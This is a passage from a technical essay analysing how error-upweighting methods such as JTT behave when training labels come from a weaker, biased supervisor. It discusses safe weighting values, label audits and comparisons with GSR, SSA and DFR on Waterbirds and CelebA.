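This is more than half exactly when m is larger than e, so whichever is more accurate on the group, the model or the supervisor, is right in most of their disagreements, however strongly their errors are related. When they share more errors, the more accurate one is right in a larger share of the disagreements, but fewer of the supervisor's mistakes show up as disagreements.

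The table compares three models with the earlier supervisor that relies on the background and mislabels 5% of the majority and 60% of the minority. The error rates of the second and third models are invented.

| Model | Group | Model wrong | Both wrong | Label right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | Majority | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses only the background | Minority | 100% | 60% | 100% |
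| Recognises birds well | Majority | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Recognises birds well | Minority | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Leans on the background more than the supervisor | Majority | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Leans on the background more than the supervisor | Minority | 80% | 55% | 83% |

JTT treats any disagreement between the identification model and a label as the model's error. This is right by definition when all the labels are correct. With a weaker supervisor, it holds in the minority if the identification model is less accurate there than the supervisor, and JTT stops training that model early to make this more likely. In the majority, it fails whenever the background predicts the true label better than the supervisor does, but JTT can still work as long as λ is below its upper limit.

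The confidence reading holds for a student that is more accurate than its supervisor in both groups, like the second model in the table. Higher average accuracy doesn't establish this, because the majority dominates the average. Encouragingly, Liu, Dong and Lei found that when supervisor and student both had data with the original skew, the students were on average more accurate than their supervisors in the worst group, on all three datasets where this could be measured.

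If the student instead resembles the third model, trusting its predictions is harmful. Such a student labels most waterbirds in forests as landbirds, and the confidence loss would train it to keep doing so even where the supervisor's label was right. A cleaning method that relabels the error set with a biased model's predictions has a similar effect.

On Waterbirds, Liu, Dong and Lei found that their remedy's relative improvement in the worst group exceeded that of the confidence loss by 3.9 percentage points with balanced supervisors and 3.4 with biased ones. Subtracting these differences from the remedy's own improvements implies that the confidence loss improved the worst group by about 6% and 29%, respectively. Both methods rely on the student, and both helped most where the supervisor was biased, which suggests that these students were more like the second model than the third. However,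 all of these students used frozen pretrained features, and a network that learns its features from the weak labels could rely much more on the background.

Sometimes neither the strong model nor the weak labels can be trusted. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a strong model that has its own bias and then learns from biased weak labels. Changing how much weight the estimate gives each source does not generally lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data. If both models misjudge a group in the same way, there may be no disagreement between them to interpret.

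### A test that is still missing

A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no test of JTT or LfF on labels from a weaker model. Liu, Dong and Lei cite both methods but do not run them. Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a difficult case of debiasing and mention JTT among the methods that discover biases automatically, but they do not list error upweighting among the methods they tried.

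The most similar method is *JointMatch* (2023), which classifies text when few examples have labels. It trains two networks on labels they produce themselves, and gives more weight to examples where their labels differ. This worked better than weighting agreements and disagreements equally, or training on only one kind. But the extra weight is meant to keep the networks from becoming too similar, and the method is not designed to find rare groups.

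Waterbirds would suit the missing experiment because its true labels and backgrounds are known. Researchers could train several weak supervisors on data with different minority shares, have each one label a separate set of pictures, and record its e_maj and e_min. They would then train students on these labels using ordinary training, JTT at a range of λ values, LfF, the confidence loss, and retraining on confident examples. Using both frozen pretrained networks and networks that learn their own features as students would show how much the results depend on the student.

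Two control sets of labels would make the results easier to interpret. The first would have the same e_maj and e_min as the weak labels, but with the errors placed at random within each group. The second would have the same overall error rate as the weak labels, but with equal rates in each group. If JTT did much worse with the real weak labels than with the first control set, the cause would have to be the pattern of errors within groups, such as a species that the supervisor always gets wrong. The difference in JTT's performance between the two control sets would measure the effect of unequal group error rates.

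Counting right and wrong labels gives testable predictions. If the ordinarily trained Waterbirds network from the first table were the supervisor, its 3.7% error rate on waterbirds on water would limit λ to 26 for that group. JTT's usual λ of 100 would be too high, but 10 would be safe in all four groups. If the supervisor were instead the network stopped after one pass, λ would have to exceed about 14 for the right labels to outweigh the wrong ones in its worst group. These limits assume that errors fall at random within each group, which the first control set would check.

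## How much trusted data do these methods need?

The safe values of λ depend on the supervisor's error rates, and nobody can measure those without some true labels. JTT and LfF also need true labels to choose their settings.

### Choosing the settings

Liu and colleagues also chose each method's settings by average validation accuracy, to see how much using group records for validation had mattered. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on new pictures.

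| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods did worse than ordinary training tuned for worst-group accuracy, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy tends to select more epochs and a weaker penalty on large parameters, both of which make memorisation easier.

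The validation set can be fairly small. With a fifth of the Waterbirds validation set, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 84.0%, and with a tenth, or 119 pictures, it was 86.9%. It dropped to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA it stayed between 81.1% and 82.2%, even with only 993 portraits.

A twentieth of the Waterbirds set is about 60 pictures, with only about six of waterbirds on land. Accuracy measured on six pictures can take only seven values, 17 points apart. As a result, many settings tie and the choice between them is random. A tenth of the set has about 12 such pictures, and the standard error of an accuracy near 85% is still 10 points. The good result at that size is therefore partly due to luck, or to a search in which most of the leading settings were similar.

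Detecting a collapse takes far fewer examples. On Waterbirds with 20% of the labels flipped, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 6.0%, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training. On 12 trusted pictures from that group, the JTT model would get about one right and the ordinary model about eight. Since JTT with λ = 1 is the same as ordinary training, Liu and colleagues argue that JTT should do at least as well as ordinary training if the validation set is large enough.

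That protection works only if the search includes low values of λ. With λ fixed at 50, Oh and colleagues' procedure could not fall back on ordinary training.

### When the supervisor labels the validation set

Suppose that the supervisor labels the validation set as well as the training set. Let a be a model's true accuracy on a group and e the share of the group that the supervisor mislabels. If there are two classes and the model's errors are unrelated to the supervisor's, the model's accuracy against the weak labels is

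measured accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, a better model still gets a higher score as long as e is below one half. If e is above one half, the ranking reverses. With 30% random errors, the differences between models' scores shrink to 40% of their true size, so telling two models apart takes roughly six times as many examples.

The supervisor that relies on the background mislabels 60% of the minority (e_min = 0.60). A perfectly correct model agrees with it on 40% of the minority, while a model that uses only the background agrees with it on 60%. Both models agree with it on 95% of the majority. Tuning for worst-group accuracy against these labels would therefore select the background-only model. Tuning for average accuracy would also select it, by 93.3% to 92.3% if the minority makes up 5% of the set.

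This comparison assumes that someone has recorded which pictures truly belong to the minority. If the groups also come from the weak labels, the "minority" is every picture whose weak label doesn't match its background, and about 70% of those are mislabelled majority pictures. The table shows the worst-group accuracy each way of scoring would give.

| Labels and groups used for scoring | Correct model | Background only | Coin toss |
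|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, true groups | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Weak labels, true groups | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Weak labels, groups from weak labels | 30% | 0% | 50% |

With weak labels, random guessing scores higher than the correct model either way, and only a model that reproduces all of the supervisor's errors gets a perfect score. Random errors cause the same problem when the groups come from the weak labels. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, the correct model would score 32%. A validation set with equal numbers of majority and minority examples reduces the problem. The correct model would then score 90% with the random supervisor and 61% with the one that relies on the background.

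### Estimating the error rates by audit

An audit, in which someone checks the labels of a small random sample, gives estimates of e_maj and e_min and so of the useful range of λ. If n examples from a group are checked, the standard error of its estimated error rate e is

√(e(1 − e) / n)

The table applies this to the supervisor that relies on the background, for which the true limits on λ are 1.5 and 19. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, assuming a 5% minority and an audit whose measured rates equal the true rates.

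| Pictures checked | Minority pictures among them | Standard error of e_min | Lower limit on λ | Standard error of e_maj | Upper limit on λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.2 to none high enough | 0.022 | 10 to 160 |
| 500 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.7 to 3.8 | 0.010 | 13 to 32 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 1.0 to 2.3 | 0.005 | 16 to 24 |

After 500 checks, any λ between about 4 and 13 would lie inside both limits. After 100 checks, the five minority pictures give almost no information about the lower limit, and the intervals are crude at that sample size. The number of minority pictures is the limiting factor, because 95 of every 100 checks go to majority pictures.

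The upper limit is much cheaper to estimate from the error set. In the idealised task, the error set contains every mislabelled majority picture, so

e_maj = (size of the error set × share of wrong labels in it) / (1 − p)

where size means the error set's share of all examples and p is again the minority's share. For this supervisor the error set is 6.75% of the data. Checking 100 of its pictures would give e_maj a standard error of about 0.003, as precise as checking about 4,500 random majority pictures. A real identification model would miss some of the wrong labels because it had memorised them, so the estimate would be somewhat low.

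An auditor who checks only the error set can't estimate e_min, because the mislabelled minority pictures lie outside it. The auditor also has to check pictures whose label agrees with the background, about 3% of which are mislabelled minority pictures.

Average rates can also hide a species that the supervisor nearly always gets wrong. An auditor can look for such species by recording the species of each bird. In an audit of 500 birds, a species that makes up a tenth of the majority would appear about 47 times, which is enough to detect an error rate of one half.

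### Reweighting with influence functions

Trusted examples can also be used to set the sample weights. Qiao and colleagues do this with influence functions in group-robust sample reweighting (GSR). They train a network on 90% of the training set and refit its last layer on the other 10% (the held-out set). They also split the usual validation set in half, using one half (the target set) to set the weights and the other to choose the settings.

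After each round of influence estimates, the weights change by

wᵢ ← max(wᵢ − β × influenceᵢ, 0)

where β is a step size, and a final step rescales them to add up to 1. The target set never trains the network directly, but the weights can still overfit to it, so Qiao and colleagues insist on separate examples for choosing the settings.

The table compares the worst-group accuracy of four methods when the labels are clean. All four use group records only from the validation set. DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains the last layer on a trusted set in which all groups are equally common. SSA (Spread Spurious Attribute) predicts the groups of the training examples.

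| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| SSA | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| GSR | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |

GSR's estimates need the matrix of second derivatives. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.5%, about the same as JTT's.

Qiao and colleagues then flipped up to 40% of the labels in the held-out set and left the target and validation sets unchanged. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. They conclude that people with a limited budget for labels should spend more of it on the quality of the target set.

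This test covers less than the noise level suggests, because the flipped labels affected only the tenth of the training data used to refit the last layer. The features came from a network trained on the original labels. A student of a weak supervisor would not have these features, which added about 18 points in the tests of neighbour correction. Qiao and colleagues also flipped labels at random, but their weighting should work for consistent errors too, because the target labels do not come from the supervisor.

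### Predicting the groups

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains the model that predicts the spurious feature partly on its own confident predictions for examples without group records. Because the model becomes confident about common groups first, the method sets a separate confidence threshold for each group so that each contributes about the same number of examples. With 993 trusted portraits and one threshold for all groups, blond men made up 0.68% of the examples the model learned from this way. With separate thresholds, they made up 29.5%, and the model's accuracy on them rose from 67.8% to 75.7%.

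SSA then groups the training examples by given label and predicted background, and applies group DRO. It worked better than JTT with small trusted sets. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, Nam and colleagues trained the background model on 58 trusted pictures, six of them from the worst group, and reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy. With a twentieth of the validation set, they reached 87.1%, 11 points above JTT.

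However, the groups still depend on the given labels, which helps explain SSA's drop from 88.7% to 74.7% on Waterbirds at 30% noise. Recognising the background perfectly would not have prevented this, because about 1,049 landbirds on land would still be labelled "waterbird" and share a recorded group with about 39 correctly labelled waterbirds on land.

Group sizes may explain why SSA declined steadily while JTT collapsed. The recorded group "landbird on land" would have about 2,466 pictures and "waterbird on land" about 1,088. Giving the two groups equal total weight requires a λ of 2.27, just under the upper limit of 2.33 for 30% noise. Group DRO does not fix equal weights, but both groups consist mostly of pictures of landbirds on land, with opposite labels. Raising the weight of one group therefore increases the loss of the other, which moves the weights back towards balance.

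### What remains of error upweighting

With clean labels, the methods that use trusted examples directly outperformed JTT on all four datasets using the same validation sets. Waterbirds exaggerates their advantage because half of its validation pictures are minority examples, about 600 compared with 240 in the training set. CelebA is a fairer test because its validation set has only about 180 blond men, compared with 1,387 in its training set. DFR still beat JTT there by 7 points.

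Error upweighting may have an advantage when the network's features are poor. Retraining the last layer cannot add a feature that the rest of the network never learned, which Qiao and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. JTT trains the whole final model on the reweighted data, so it could in principle improve the features. Neither Qiao and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues compare the two approaches on a network trained from the start on a weak model's labels.

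The error set can also serve as a list of labels to check. The table shows what would happen in the idealised task if people checked every label in the error set of the Waterbirds training data and corrected the wrong ones.

| Supervisor | Labels to check | Wrong labels corrected | Minority pictures with right labels | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | about 672 | about 456 | 216 | 24 |
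| Leans on the background | about 324 | about 228 | 96 | 144 |
| Relies on the background entirely | about 228 | about 228 | 0 | 240 |

After this check, e_maj is zero and λ has no upper limit. For the supervisor that relies on the background, 324 checks would make any λ above 1.5 workable, fewer than the audit needed to find a safe range. The third supervisor's error set contains no minority pictures, so checking it would not help with those pictures. To help with those, someone would have to find waterbirds on land among the pictures whose labels match the background.

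### When nobody can supply trusted labels

Some published methods need no group records. One of them, SELF, scored 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA in the comparison by Qiao and colleagues. SELF retrains the last layer on examples where two models disagree, using those examples' given labels, so it still relies on the labels being correct. Recording groups requires someone to know what the spurious feature is, which Liu and colleagues expect to be difficult in practice.

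If people can check only the easier examples, an audit will underestimate e_maj and e_min, because the supervisor probably makes fewer mistakes on those examples. The estimated upper limit on λ will then be too high and the lower limit too low.

One substitute for trusted data is a similar task with known answers. Researchers could train the same kind of supervisor on it, measure the supervisor's error rates by group, and reuse a λ that works there. This assumes that the supervisor relies on the spurious feature about equally in both tasks, which nobody could confirm without true labels for the real task.

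The other precaution is to use a small λ. In a two-class task with random errors within each group, upweighting with λ = 3 tolerates error rates of up to 25% in the majority and 75% in the minority. With λ = 50, the limits are 2% and 98%. Using the smaller value therefore sacrifices only minorities that the supervisor mislabels more than 75% of the time, and it allows a majority error rate more than ten times as high.
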